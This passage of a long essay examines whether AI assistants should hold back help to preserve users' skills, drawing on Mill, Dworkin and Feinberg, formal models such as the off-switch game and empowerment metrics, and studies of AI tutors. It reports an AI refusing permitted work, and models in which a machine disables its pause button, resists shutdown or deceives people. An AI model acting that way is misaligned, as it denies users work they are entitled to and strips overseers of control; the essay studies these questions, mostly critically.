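Mill made one exception that seems to help Russell. He thought the law should not enforce a contract by which a person sells himself into slavery. He argued that we normally leave a person's choices alone out of respect for his liberty, but this choice gives up all his future liberty. We also usually assume that a person who stays in a situation voluntarily finds it bearable, but we can't assume this of a slave, who isn't free to leave. Dworkin thought part of this argument was wrong, because the man might be right that slavery would serve his interests best. He kept a narrow principle, that interfering with a person's freedom can be right if it preserves a wider range of freedom for that person.

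Losing a skill is mostly unlike slavery. If the learner never learns to write, he has no master who can order him around or bring him back if he leaves, and he can start practising later. He lacks one ability, and may gain time to use others. Some choices are hard to reverse but do little harm. Dworkin's example is chess, which a person may find hard to give up once he is good at it, though it doesn't endanger his way of life. Mill, too, observed that life constantly requires people to accept some limit on their freedom.

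The resemblance grows as a person loses more of his abilities. Someone who can't write at all without the assistant will keep using it even if he is unhappy with it, so his continued use is little evidence that he is content. If he could no longer judge the help he got, or imagine dismissing the helper, he would have lost much of his power to make later choices, even though the assistant still followed his instructions. The passengers on Russell's cruise ship may be in that position, but they would have reached it through thousands of small requests, none of them equivalent to signing the contract.

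Even when a person sold himself into slavery, Mill proposed only that nobody should enforce the contract. The person could keep working for his master or leave. The equivalent for AI would be to keep it easy to stop using, for example by refusing to enforce a ten-year subscription or by requiring companies to let customers take their records elsewhere. An AI that made people practise doing things themselves would go well beyond Mill's exception for slavery contracts.

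### Which self decides

In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving, while a willing addict is content with it. If a learner who asks an assistant to write his essay resembles the unwilling addict, the assistant can justify declining as a way to help him resist an urge he doesn't want to act on. This justification doesn't apply if he doesn't mind the urge.

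It would be hard for an assistant to know which he is. Critics of Frankfurt, including Gary Watson, also asked why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire. Nir Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes judging a person mistaken by his own standards, including those of his "true" or "ideal" self, from judging him by standards wholly outside him. Judging him by his own standards seems less insulting, but an ideal self cannot object to what others claim on its behalf. Dworkin saw nothing to gain from pretending that we aren't interfering with a person because he would choose the interference if he were fully rational.

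It is safer to rely on what the person has actually said. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus knows the Sirens' song will enchant him, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to free him. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to analyse how people restrict their own later choices, and such arrangements are now called Ulysses contracts. The learner could make one by telling the assistant on Monday to refuse him finished essays until the end of term, whatever he says on a Sunday. Dworkin thinks the crew may ignore Odysseus even if he claims to have changed his mind, because that is the change he wanted to guard against.

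A Ulysses contract justifies refusal better than the other arguments do, because the learner agreed to it in advance, but it applies only to people who make one. Odysseus knew what would change his mind, and the danger ended once his ship had passed the Sirens. But a term lasts months, and in that time the learner might fall ill, or find that he cares about history and not about writing. Mill doubted that any agreements, except those about money, should be impossible to withdraw from. He also cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that promises of personal service should bind only for a limited time.

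As Arneson explains it, Feinberg gives authority to the present self. Young people may choose to smoke although they know that older people tend to regret it, and that regret gives nobody the right to stop them. By the same reasoning, the assistant can't refuse to help the learner at forty on the grounds that he will regret it at sixty. But people may also commit their future selves, so Monday's agreement still holds on Sunday. Taken literally, this gives authority to whichever self acts first, so a contract a man makes at twenty could still bind him at sixty.

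Dworkin gives the later self a bigger role, at least with children. A parent who restricts a child is betting that the child will one day see the restriction as wise. With adults and AI, that later approval is too easy to get. A man whose assistant has made him do his own writing for ten years may be glad of it, and so may a man whose assistant has written everything for him. Each man's judgment has been shaped by the treatment he approves of, so his approval can't show which treatment was right.

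As with the sales manager's reports, the assistant should hold the learner to Monday's decision during a lapse, but not if the learner has since decided it was a mistake. The assistant often won't be able to tell which it is, so the learner should also be able to cancel the agreement with a few days' notice, long enough that one bad evening can't end it.

### Six ways of holding back

An assistant can limit its help without refusing. The table shows six ways it might respond to the learner, roughly in order of how much they interfere with his choice.

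| Form | What the assistant does on Sunday | What the learner must do to get the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | Writes the essay and mentions that he will get little practice from it | Nothing more |
| Asking | Asks whether he wants the whole essay or comments on a draft | Answer the question |
| A default he can change | Starts with an outline and some questions | Change the setting |
| A delay | Promises the essay in an hour | Wait |
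| A limit agreed in advance | Declines, as he instructed on Monday | Cancel the agreement and wait out the notice |
| Refusal | Declines, though he never agreed to this | Go elsewhere |

Warning the learner is like putting a label on poison, which Mill would have required because he thought no buyer could wish not to know the danger. But the learner will know after the first warning, and repeating it every week would be nagging. Asking him is often more useful, because his answer may show that he is mistaken, in a hurry or content.

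A default works partly because people tend not to change it. If the learner doesn't know about it, it may influence him more than an open question would. It counts as mild only if the assistant tells him about it and he can switch it off quickly.

Dworkin suggested waiting periods before grave and irreversible decisions, like the one for divorcing couples. Handing over one essay is neither grave nor irreversible. The effect of a delay also depends on the deadline. An hour's wait is a nuisance at six in the evening but amounts to a refusal half an hour before the class. Delays are hardest on people with little time to spare. Mill made a similar objection to taxing alcohol merely to discourage drinking, because a higher price is a prohibition for anyone who can't afford it.

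A limit the learner agreed to in advance can stop him as firmly as a refusal, but it interferes less because he chose it. It arguably interferes less than even a delay he never agreed to. Who decides how hard the essay is to get matters more than the difficulty itself.

None of the arguments above justifies refusing this learner without his agreement. He is competent and harms nobody, one essay is a small loss, and the assistant can try milder measures. If he were training as a nurse, a refusal might protect his future patients, but it would then be for their good rather than his.

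According to *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005), Feinberg held that a person's sovereignty over his own life is all or nothing, so the state may not use even slight coercion to prevent great self-harm. Arneson replies that a seat-belt law restricts people far less than a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice they make. The disagreement matters less than it seems to for an assistant, because telling, asking and an open default coerce nobody, so Feinberg and Arneson could both accept them for any adult. A delay or a firm limit is more contentious. The assistant should get the learner's consent before using either, because that would answer Feinberg's objection.

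### Where the answer changes

Mill did not extend his principle to children. He wanted the state to make education compulsory, with yearly public examinations to check that every child acquired and retained a minimum of knowledge. An AI tutor may therefore refuse to write a twelve-year-old's essay if her parents or teachers, who have the authority to decide this, have decided that it should. But Feinberg warned that children will not become responsible adults if others keep treating them as children past a certain point. The limits should loosen as she grows up, and at sixteen she might set some herself.

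Some adults need assistance to act at all. Suppose the learner has had a stroke, and can follow an argument but can't find the words to write one. If he tells the assistant what he thinks caused a war and it turns this into an essay, he is directing the work, which is what the independent-living movement meant by independence. A refusal would keep him out of the course. The assistant can't tell from the request alone whether he is unable to write or would rather not, and making him prove that he can't would be an imposition. Mill opposed requiring a medical certificate for every purchase of poison because it would make legitimate use always expensive and sometimes impossible. A default that anyone can switch off without giving a reason avoids this problem. If he wants to recover his ability to write, he can still agree to a limit on the assistant's help.

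An AI has no good reason to withhold help in an emergency. A father whose child has swallowed bleach needs instructions at once, and can learn first aid later. Any limit on help that he agreed to in advance should lapse, just as Odysseus's crew would surely have untied him if the ship had been sinking. Mill would allow force to stop someone crossing an unsafe bridge only if there was no time to warn him or he was in no state to heed a warning. Skills usually fade slowly enough for an AI to warn people, so Mill's example gives it little reason to protect a skill by force.

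Commercial interests complicate both compliance and refusal. Mill called alcohol dealers' interest in drunkenness "a real evil" and thought it justified the state in restricting them and demanding guarantees, but not in banning the trade. A company that charges by use earns more when the learner hands over more work, so it benefits from an assistant that always complies. But it can also profit from refusing, since it could save computing costs by declining to write long essays, or reserve full help for its expensive plan, and describe either as concern for his education.

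The legal scholar Duncan Kennedy disputes that only a person's incapacity can justify paternalism, which he bases on empathy or love. A company that profits from limiting its AI's help can hardly claim those motives. It should at least show users every limit, explain it, and earn nothing from lifting it.

### Limits that people set together

Suppose the learner's class has twenty students, who meet to discuss each other's essays. If most of them hand in essays written by an AI, the discussion is dull, and anyone who wrote their own gets little out of it. Each student might prefer a class in which everyone writes, but still use the AI as long as the others do. If they all agreed to ban the AI from writing finished essays for them, they could have that class, which none of them could get alone.

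Dworkin argues that laws limiting the working week need not be paternalistic. Workers may all want shorter hours, but each gains by working longer while the others stop, so they need a law that holds everyone to the limit. He quotes Mill, who says such laws serve "not to overrule the judgment of individuals" about their interests but to give effect to it. A shared limit would therefore suit the part of Russell's argument that describes a tragedy of the commons.

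But if the class votes fifteen to five, the rule imposes the judgement of fifteen people on the other five. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster stressed that people who write constitutions often bind others rather than themselves. The five have less reason to complain if they knew the rule before they enrolled, or if they can join another class.

A national law requiring AI assistants to refuse help for people's own good would leave users with no alternative, and it would be crude. Mill opposed limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation, because it inconvenienced everyone because of those who drank too much and treated working people like children. Governments can encourage a skill without restricting anyone. Beyond a compulsory minimum of education, Mill wanted voluntary examinations, with a certificate for anyone who passed. A city could similarly offer free classes and a certificate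 in unaided writing, and let learners decide how to use their AI assistants.

The class's decision is still more legitimate than one a machine makes for it. The five can argue against the rule, find out who supports it and try to reverse it next term. They can't do any of this if an assistant starts refusing to write essays because it infers from its records that students need the practice. Even if it correctly inferred that most of the class would vote for a limit, that would only justify suggesting a vote.

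## Mathematical models of an assistant that values human ability

Russell's claim that a good machine would sometimes hold back rests on a mathematical model called the assistance game. The standard version explains well why a machine would defer to people, but designers must add facts about human skill and short-sightedness before it can explain why a machine would hold back. Some researchers have set aside the question of what people want and instead designed machines to increase what people can do.

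### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, s, and each chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on both actions, and both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the human's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ stands for what the human cares about. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it observes what the human does.

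Because the human and the robot share one reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If her θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples and would make two of them if she were working alone. From this, the robot would learn only that θ was below 0.5. If it had started with all values equally likely, it would estimate θ at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot can infer that she likes both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

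Similarly, someone who wanted to keep an ability could show this wish by asking for less help than she would like at the time.

Finding the best play takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that needs much less computation and also works when the human isn't perfectly rational. Most early studies still used around ten possible values of θ or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a method for games with about 10^400 possible values.

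### Why uncertainty makes the machine defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that does not know how much an action it is considering is worth to the human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off, an outcome worth 0.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits and she correctly chooses whether to allow the action, she gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, which averages 6. Waiting for someone who always chooses correctly is never worse than acting, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

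The result depends on the human choosing well. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better to act at once when e is above 0.4. If the robot is 99 per cent sure the action is good, that threshold falls to 0.01. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

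This is awkward for Russell because the more readily a machine attributes a person's instructions to short-sightedness, the less reason it has to obey them, including the instruction to stop holding back. In this model, people can override the machine only if it remains unsure enough about what they want, or if it estimates that they care a lot about getting their own way.

### Tying laces for a hundred mornings

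Designers can include a person's skill in the state of the world. The machine then needs an estimate of how practice builds the skill and disuse weakens it, such as the simple rule given earlier for the sales manager's Spanish. It must also estimate the person's current skill, and work done with help is a poor guide to that. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, predictions based on people's performance with AI overestimated how well those who had asked for help would do without it.

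Once skill is part of the state, the machine can compare helping a person with teaching them. Suppose a man cannot tie his laces, and the model covers 100 mornings. He loses 5 units of utility by learning, then 0.1 each morning from the effort of tying them, which he does every day to keep in practice. If he doesn't learn, the machine ties them at no loss to him, but it is absent one morning in 20, and he loses 2 units each time.

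If the machine always helps, he can expect five bad mornings, a total loss of 10. If he learns, his loss is 5 + 100 × 0.1 = 15, so the machine should help. But if doing it himself is worth 0.1 a day to him, that cancels out the daily effort. His loss from learning is then only 5, and the machine should teach him.

| Machine absent | Value to him of tying them himself, per day | Cost of always helping | Cost of learning | Cheaper |
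|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 morning in 20 | 0 | 10 | 15 | Helping |
| 1 morning in 20 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | Learning |
| 1 morning in 200 | 0 | 1 | 15 | Helping |
| 1 morning in 200 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | Helping |
| 1 morning in 200 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 | Equal |

If the machine is absent a share q of the time and tying his own laces is worth v a day, learning wins over 100 mornings when

v > 0.15 − 2q

The more reliable the machine, the more his reason to learn to tie his laces depends on how much he values doing it himself. This remains largely true over a longer period. Over 10,000 mornings the effort of learning hardly matters, but if the machine is absent one morning in 200, he would still have to value tying his own laces at about 0.09 a day for learning to be worthwhile.

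He could also keep the skill by practising only one morning in five and letting the machine tie his laces on the others. With the less reliable machine, his loss would be about 7.4 even if he got nothing out of tying his laces, which is lower than under either of the other plans. With the more reliable machine, it would be about 7, compared with 1 if the machine always helped. Occasional practice is therefore worthwhile when the machine often fails, but not when it hardly ever does.

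But the machine doesn't know v. Suppose it is absent one morning in 200 and considers v equally likely to be 0 or 0.3. Helping the man gives him a payoff of -1 either way. Teaching him gives -15 if v is 0 and 15 if v is 0.3, for an average of 0. If the machine asks him and he answers accurately, it can help when v is 0 and teach when v is 0.3, for an average of 7. Asking is valuable for the same reason as waiting in the off-switch game, and it goes wrong in the same way if his answer is mistaken.

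### What a request reveals

The machine might try to learn v by watching what he asks for. In the version where the machine is absent one morning in 20 and tying his own laces is worth 0.1 a day, he would clearly do better to learn. But suppose he has a mild present bias, counting everything after today at 0.9 of its value. Learning today costs 5. Learning tomorrow feels like 4.5, plus about 0.09 for the risk that the machine will be absent then. So he asks the machine to tie his laces today and plans to learn tomorrow, when he will face the same choice.

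If he doesn't see this coming, he may put it off for all 100 mornings and lose about 10, when he could have lost 5. He would still put it off even if he counted the future at 0.97 of its value. This supports Russell, because the sales manager with a realistic present bias wrote most of her reports. The man's bias does more damage because the effort of learning comes all at once, while he loses almost nothing with each day's delay.

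A machine with no model of present bias would treat each of those requests as a lasting wish for help. It might start with even odds on whether he wants to be able to tie his laces or wants only ease, and assume that a man who wanted the ability would ask for help on 10 per cent of mornings and a man who wanted ease on 90 per cent. Each request would then multiply the odds in favour of ease by nine, so ten requests would raise them to about 3.5 billion to one. If the machine instead allowed for present bias, and expected a man who wanted the ability to ask on 80 per cent of mornings, ten requests would raise the odds to only about three to one.

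A machine that models present bias won't conclude that a man doesn't want to learn just because he keeps asking for help. But it still can't determine from his requests whether he does, because the same requests fit a man with a strong wish to learn and a strong bias, or a man with neither. Assuming present bias also gives designers a good deal of power. If they decide that people who want to learn ask for help as often as people who don't, no number of requests can count against their view that he wants to learn.

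The test suggested earlier, in which each man chooses for next week as well as for today, could help the machine tell the two men apart. A man can also tell the machine what he wants, since statements count as actions in the assistance game. But the machine would then have to judge whether he meant what he said or only felt he ought to say it.

An assistant can be simpler when the user clearly wants to learn. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) describes an assistant for shared control in fields such as performance driving and surgical training. It estimates how well the user would do from a given situation with and without help, then guides her towards situations that are hard enough to learn from but not beyond her ability. The method assumes that she wants the skill, which is reasonable for a trainee surgeon but not for everyone an assistant might help.

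Another difficulty is that help may change what the man wants. In the original game, θ never changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences differ from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins. It proves that without this restriction, there are basic limits to what an assistant can learn. Its guarantees therefore don't cover a man who stops caring about his laces because a machine has tied them for ten years.

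### Counting what a person can do

Russell notes that even a machine that knows nothing about human preferences will take "empowering" actions, which give people more to choose from. Some researchers have made this the machine's whole objective. They start from a measure called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005:

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

A is the person's action or sequence of actions, S′ is the state that follows, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much one learns about the later state from knowing the action. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose actions. If the result of every action is certain, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. A woman who can walk to any of eight rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If someone locks all but two of the rooms, she has 1 bit. A second door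 into the same room adds nothing. A lift that goes to a random floor whichever button she presses gives her 0 bits.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested an assistant that tries to increase empowerment. In one simulation, heavy blocks surrounded a person at the centre of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see where the person wanted to go. With this assistant, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials.

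Du and colleagues compared an assistant that values human ability with assistants that tried to infer the person's goal. When a goal-inferring assistant chose between two possible goals, one of them correct, the person always succeeded and took about half as many steps. The success rate fell to 55 per cent when neither goal was correct, and was 50 per cent when the assistant treated every square as a possible goal. Sometimes the assistant put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue.

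They also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could change the player's commands but was not given the site's location. True empowerment takes too long to compute during play, so the team rewarded the copilot for keeping the craft in positions from which ten random continuations of the flight would end in widely different places. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot, compared with 17 per cent with one trained without the extra reward. Players also rated their control somewhat higher with this copilot, but that difference could be due to chance.

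When Du and colleagues gave the reward too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Hovering keeps the player's options open, because the craft can still land almost anywhere, but it stops the player from landing, which is the player's goal.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) defines effective empowerment as how much a person's actions affect later states, given how she actually behaves. In complicated settings, this is easier to estimate than a measure based on how she might behave. With simulated partners, the paper's assistant did better than earlier ones in harder versions of the block puzzle and in the cooking game Overcooked. The paper also proves that raising effective empowerment guarantees a person a minimum average reward over a long enough period, provided that she can eventually reach every state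 and that her possible aims are spread evenly over those states.

People's real aims are not spread so evenly. The measure also leaves out abilities that a person doesn't use. If a woman always walks home the same way, her choice of route has an effective empowerment of zero, even if she could find another. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would have no direct reason to keep other routes open for her.

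*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing computer code. The assistant completes the longest stretch of text that is predictable enough according to a language model, then stops so that the programmer makes the design decisions. The assistant can hold back in this way without guessing what she is building. But the method protects her decisions, not her skills, because predictable code is often what a beginner needs to practise. A household robot following the same rule would tie everyone's shoelaces, because that task is so predictable.

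### Power as a machine's objective

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals a person can attain instead of the states her actions can produce. For each goal she might have, the machine estimates the probability V that she would achieve it, allowing for her mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. In the version they favour, her power in bits is

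W = log₂ (sum of V² over all goals)

Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of two goals they choose has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone with four goals and an even chance of achieving each has log₂ (4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes a few reliable choices count for more than many uncertain ones.

They tried this in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and a goal that the robot did not know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. That is roughly the help one would want from a machine that respects human ability, but the test covered only one very simple task.

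*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives similar formulas from stated principles and works out what a machine would do in small invented situations, without new experiments. The machine would limit the number of options it offered, because people choose badly when they have too many. It would tell people in advance how it would respond to their commands, so that they could plan. In one example, a patient person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and the machine asks her to confirm each command once before obeying.

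Some of the results are less welcome. The machine would usually stop people from destroying it, because they would lose its help for good. It would also disable its pause button if its help was valuable enough. People's dependence on the machine would give it a reason to stay on, because the less they could do without it, the more power they would lose by pausing it. It might also deceive people about one another if the truth would make cooperation fail. They might then achieve more of their goals, but they would act less on reasons of their own. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty to discourage such deception.

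### A passenger with an obedient crew

None of these measures necessarily distinguishes what a person can do herself from what she can have done for her. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, a passenger on Russell's cruise ship whose crew will reliably carry out any of 1,000 orders has about 10 bits of power, while a fisherman who can do 100 things with his own hands has about 6.6. A machine could give her that high score simply by obeying her, even though she might have no power if the crew vanished.

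By the standard of the independent-living movement, someone who directs good help is independent, and a score that gave her no credit for what her assistants do would be worse than this one. But this score measures only what she can bring about with her assistants there, so it would not show that she had lost every skill of her own.

Heitzig and Potham propose fixing this by making the machine assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or working against people, which would give it a reason to make them less dependent on it. In the shoelace example, this amounts to overstating how often the machine is absent. A machine that is absent one morning in 200, but plans as if it were absent one in 20, would teach the man whenever tying his laces was worth more than 0.05 a day to him, instead of 0.14. If it assumed an absence rate above 7.5 per cent, it would teach him even if he saw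 no value in it. Whoever chose the false rate would therefore be deciding how far to push people towards skills they don't want.

Designers could instead calculate how much power a person would have without the machine's help, and forbid the machine from letting that power fall below a set level. Heitzig and Potham mention a limit of this kind for their own measure, but warn that a machine might be unable to meet it. Designers would also need a way to tell which abilities matter. Five bits of unaided power means that a person can reliably bring about 32 different outcomes, but these could be as trivial as the choices open to Raz's Man in the Pit.

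*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) addresses the problem that giving one person more power can take it from someone else. Suppose Ana and Ben can each reach four rooms, which gives them 2 bits of power each. A robot that works for Ana moves boxes out of her way and leaves them outside Ben's door. She can now reach eight rooms, and he can't leave his own. The robot's action counts as a success if only Ana's power is measured.

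Heitzig and Potham's machine would add up 2^(−W) for everyone and try to keep the total low. Moving the boxes would raise the total from 0.5 to 1.125, so the machine would leave them in place. With this setting, no gain to one other person can justify taking away someone's last choice between two things, but large gains to two other people can. The designers could prevent this by choosing a stronger setting.

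The measures can also favour abilities that nobody wants. A machine that gave every goal equal weight would value a person's ability to shoe a horse as much as their ability to tie their laces. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by how likely people are to have it, and updating the weights based on what people do. Designers could then combine an assistance game with a machine that only empowers people, in any proportion.

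But this brings back the problem of biased requests. If a man asked for help every morning, the machine would gradually infer that he didn't care about tying his own laces. Designers could make the weights change more slowly, so that a month of requests made little difference. The machine would then also be slow to stop teaching a man who had really lost interest.

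## Designing assistants and workplaces that keep people able

Designers can already build assistants that leave part of the work to the user, and employers and regulators can require practice. These methods mostly suit people who have decided that a skill is worth keeping, or whose school or employer has decided it for them, because no machine can yet work out how much a person values doing things themselves.

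### Hints in place of answers

An assistant can give a learner the next step instead of the solution. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, and pupils practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

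The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints without giving the answer. The table shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences between classes.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
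|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils who practised with the plain chatbot did 17 per cent worse in the exam than those who had only books. GPT Tutor removed nearly all of that loss, but pupils who used it learned no more than they would have from a textbook. Given the margin of error, its true effect could be between a fall of about 9 per cent in scores and a rise of 7 per cent.

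The hints may not fully explain GPT Tutor's better results. Teachers had also given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, whereas GPT Base gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier manuscript of the study, argues that the chatbot's mistakes were not the main problem, because pupils did not do clearly worse in the exam on the kinds of problem it often got wrong. But on problems where it made no mistakes, the estimated exam loss was only 3.5 points and could have been chance, so the mistakes may have caused some of the harm. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which removes that harm but also gives pupils less reason to check an answer.

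Pupils who used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't. So asking pupils which tool taught them more would not be a reliable way for a school to choose between them. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show what pupils remembered later.

OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google and Anthropic offer similar modes. These modes ask questions and give hints, much as GPT Tutor did, but the user can switch them off mid-problem. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and another member of staff made sure nobody opened another website. A pupil at home has no such supervision, so the GPT Tutor result may not hold there.

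Evidence on newer AI tutors is encouraging, but it still doesn't show what pupils do when they can easily get a complete answer. In 2025 Google and the tutoring company Eedi ran a trial with 165 pupils at British secondary schools. Some worked with human tutors and others with Google's LearnLM, whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. Pupils with LearnLM solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on the next topic, against 60.7 per cent for those with human tutors alone. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026), a study of disadvantaged pupils, concludes that an AI mentor can help pupils manage their own learning if it isn't allowed to give them answers.

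### An attempt before help

Designers can also make people think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements but picked out the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

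Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others met one of three obstacles, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions: they had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who met an obstacle. The obstacles also raised the share who found the right ingredient in these cases from 8 to 27 per cent. But people who had no AI found it 49 per cent of the time, so the obstacles recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost when the AI was wrong.

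The obstacles also did not improve results overall. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with an obstacle and 56 per cent without one. If they did better when the AI was wrong but no better overall, they probably rejected a few more of its good suggestions.

Buçinca and her colleagues report that people disliked the designs that helped them most, though the evidence for this is mixed. On average, people found the system more complex with an obstacle. They also trusted and liked it less, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that the people who liked and trusted the system most did worst when it was wrong. With obstacles, only people who enjoy hard thinking clearly improved on the whole task, including choosing a replacement, when the AI was wrong.

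The experiment did not test what people could do afterwards without the AI. Having to choose first should give the most practice, because the person does the whole task every time, whereas someone made to wait 30 seconds can spend the time thinking about something else. The weak link that Wu and colleagues found between working first and improving is consistent with this. Choosing first adds time to every decision, including the many where the AI was right. A hospital or a bank can require it of staff more easily than a company can require it of customers.

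### Help that fades

Designers of robots that help people move again after a stroke face a similar problem. If the robot does too little, the patient can't complete the movement, and if it does too much, the patient stops trying. Arantes, Bressan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of a novel real-time adaptive assist-as-needed controller*, call it "slacking" when patients let the robot guide movements they could make themselves.

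Engineers answer it with assist-as-needed control, which changes the amount of help after each attempt. According to *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, several such methods share one form, which for help can be written

new help = f × (old help) + g × (error)

The error is how far the movement fell short. The gain, g, sets how strongly the robot responds to it. The forgetting factor, f, is below 1, so the robot gives a little less help each time unless the error is large enough to offset the reduction. With f at 0.8 and g at 0.5, a robot that starts with 10 units of help gives 8 after one perfect attempt, 6.4 after two and about 1 after ten. If the patient keeps falling short by 2 units, the help settles at 5. With f at 1, the help would stay at 10 even if every attempt were perfect.

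Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a rule of this kind. They asked what robot force would minimise

½ × (error)² + ½λ × (force)²

where λ sets how much the designers mind the robot's using force. To predict the next error, they used a model of how people learn a movement. People also relax when their errors are small, and f_H is the share of their effort that carries over from one step to the next. The best forgetting factor for the robot turned out to be

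f = f_H / (λK² + 1)

where K is the stiffness of the leg. The bottom of the fraction is always greater than 1, so the robot has to let go faster than the person does. If it let go more slowly, the person would relax first and the robot would end up carrying the leg.

Emken and colleagues tried the rule on ten healthy people walking on a treadmill while a robot pushed each person's left leg too high. The rule prevented large errors while people learned to resist the push. Because everyone's steps vary, the robot would have kept making corrections forever, so the researchers had it ignore errors within each person's normal range. Its help could then fade to zero.

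Trials with patients are small, and their results are less clear. Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, reviewed 13 trials in which the groups differed mainly in how the robot helped. In one trial, with 38 stroke patients, assist-as-needed produced better results than a fixed amount of help. In another, with 14 people with spinal cord injuries, both groups moved better and the assist-as-needed group moved more smoothly. However, *Effects of Assist-As-Needed Upper Extremity Robotic Therapy after Incomplete Spinal Cord Injury* reports that this trial recruited too few people to show a clinical difference.

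Giving people less help can also slow their progress. The review *The effects of error-augmentation versus error-reduction paradigms in robotic therapy* describes a trial in which 13 stroke patients practised grasping. Those who had help throughout gained 5.3 points on a test of arm and hand function, while those who had none for the first half gained 2.8. A patient who can't close his hand gets little practice from trying to do it without help. A beginner presumably also learns little from an assistant that offers only hints she can't understand.

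A language tutor could apply the rule to the sales manager's Spanish by giving fewer suggestions per paragraph as she makes fewer mistakes. The rule depends on counting mistakes, so it suits grammar better than advice on a family quarrel. It would also eventually leave the manager writing everything herself. Patients want that kind of independence, but her employer may not want it for her. The employer might prefer to phase out help on one report in five and keep full help on the rest.

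### An agent that teaches beside the agent that works

In *Agents That Teach*, Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) at the consulting company Accenture take a different approach, adding teaching without changing the help the AI gives. Their prototype, SHIELD, runs beside a programmer's coding agent. The agent records what it changed, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was, and SHIELD searches this record for ideas the programmer may not know.

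In one example, a program resends a failed payment message at fixed intervals. The coding agent changes it to wait longer after each failure, with a random variation so that many programs don't all retry at once. SHIELD then queues a question about the change for the programmer. If her answer shows that she only half understands it, she gets a short lesson and later another question. SHIELD tracks what she knows so that it won't explain things she has already mastered.

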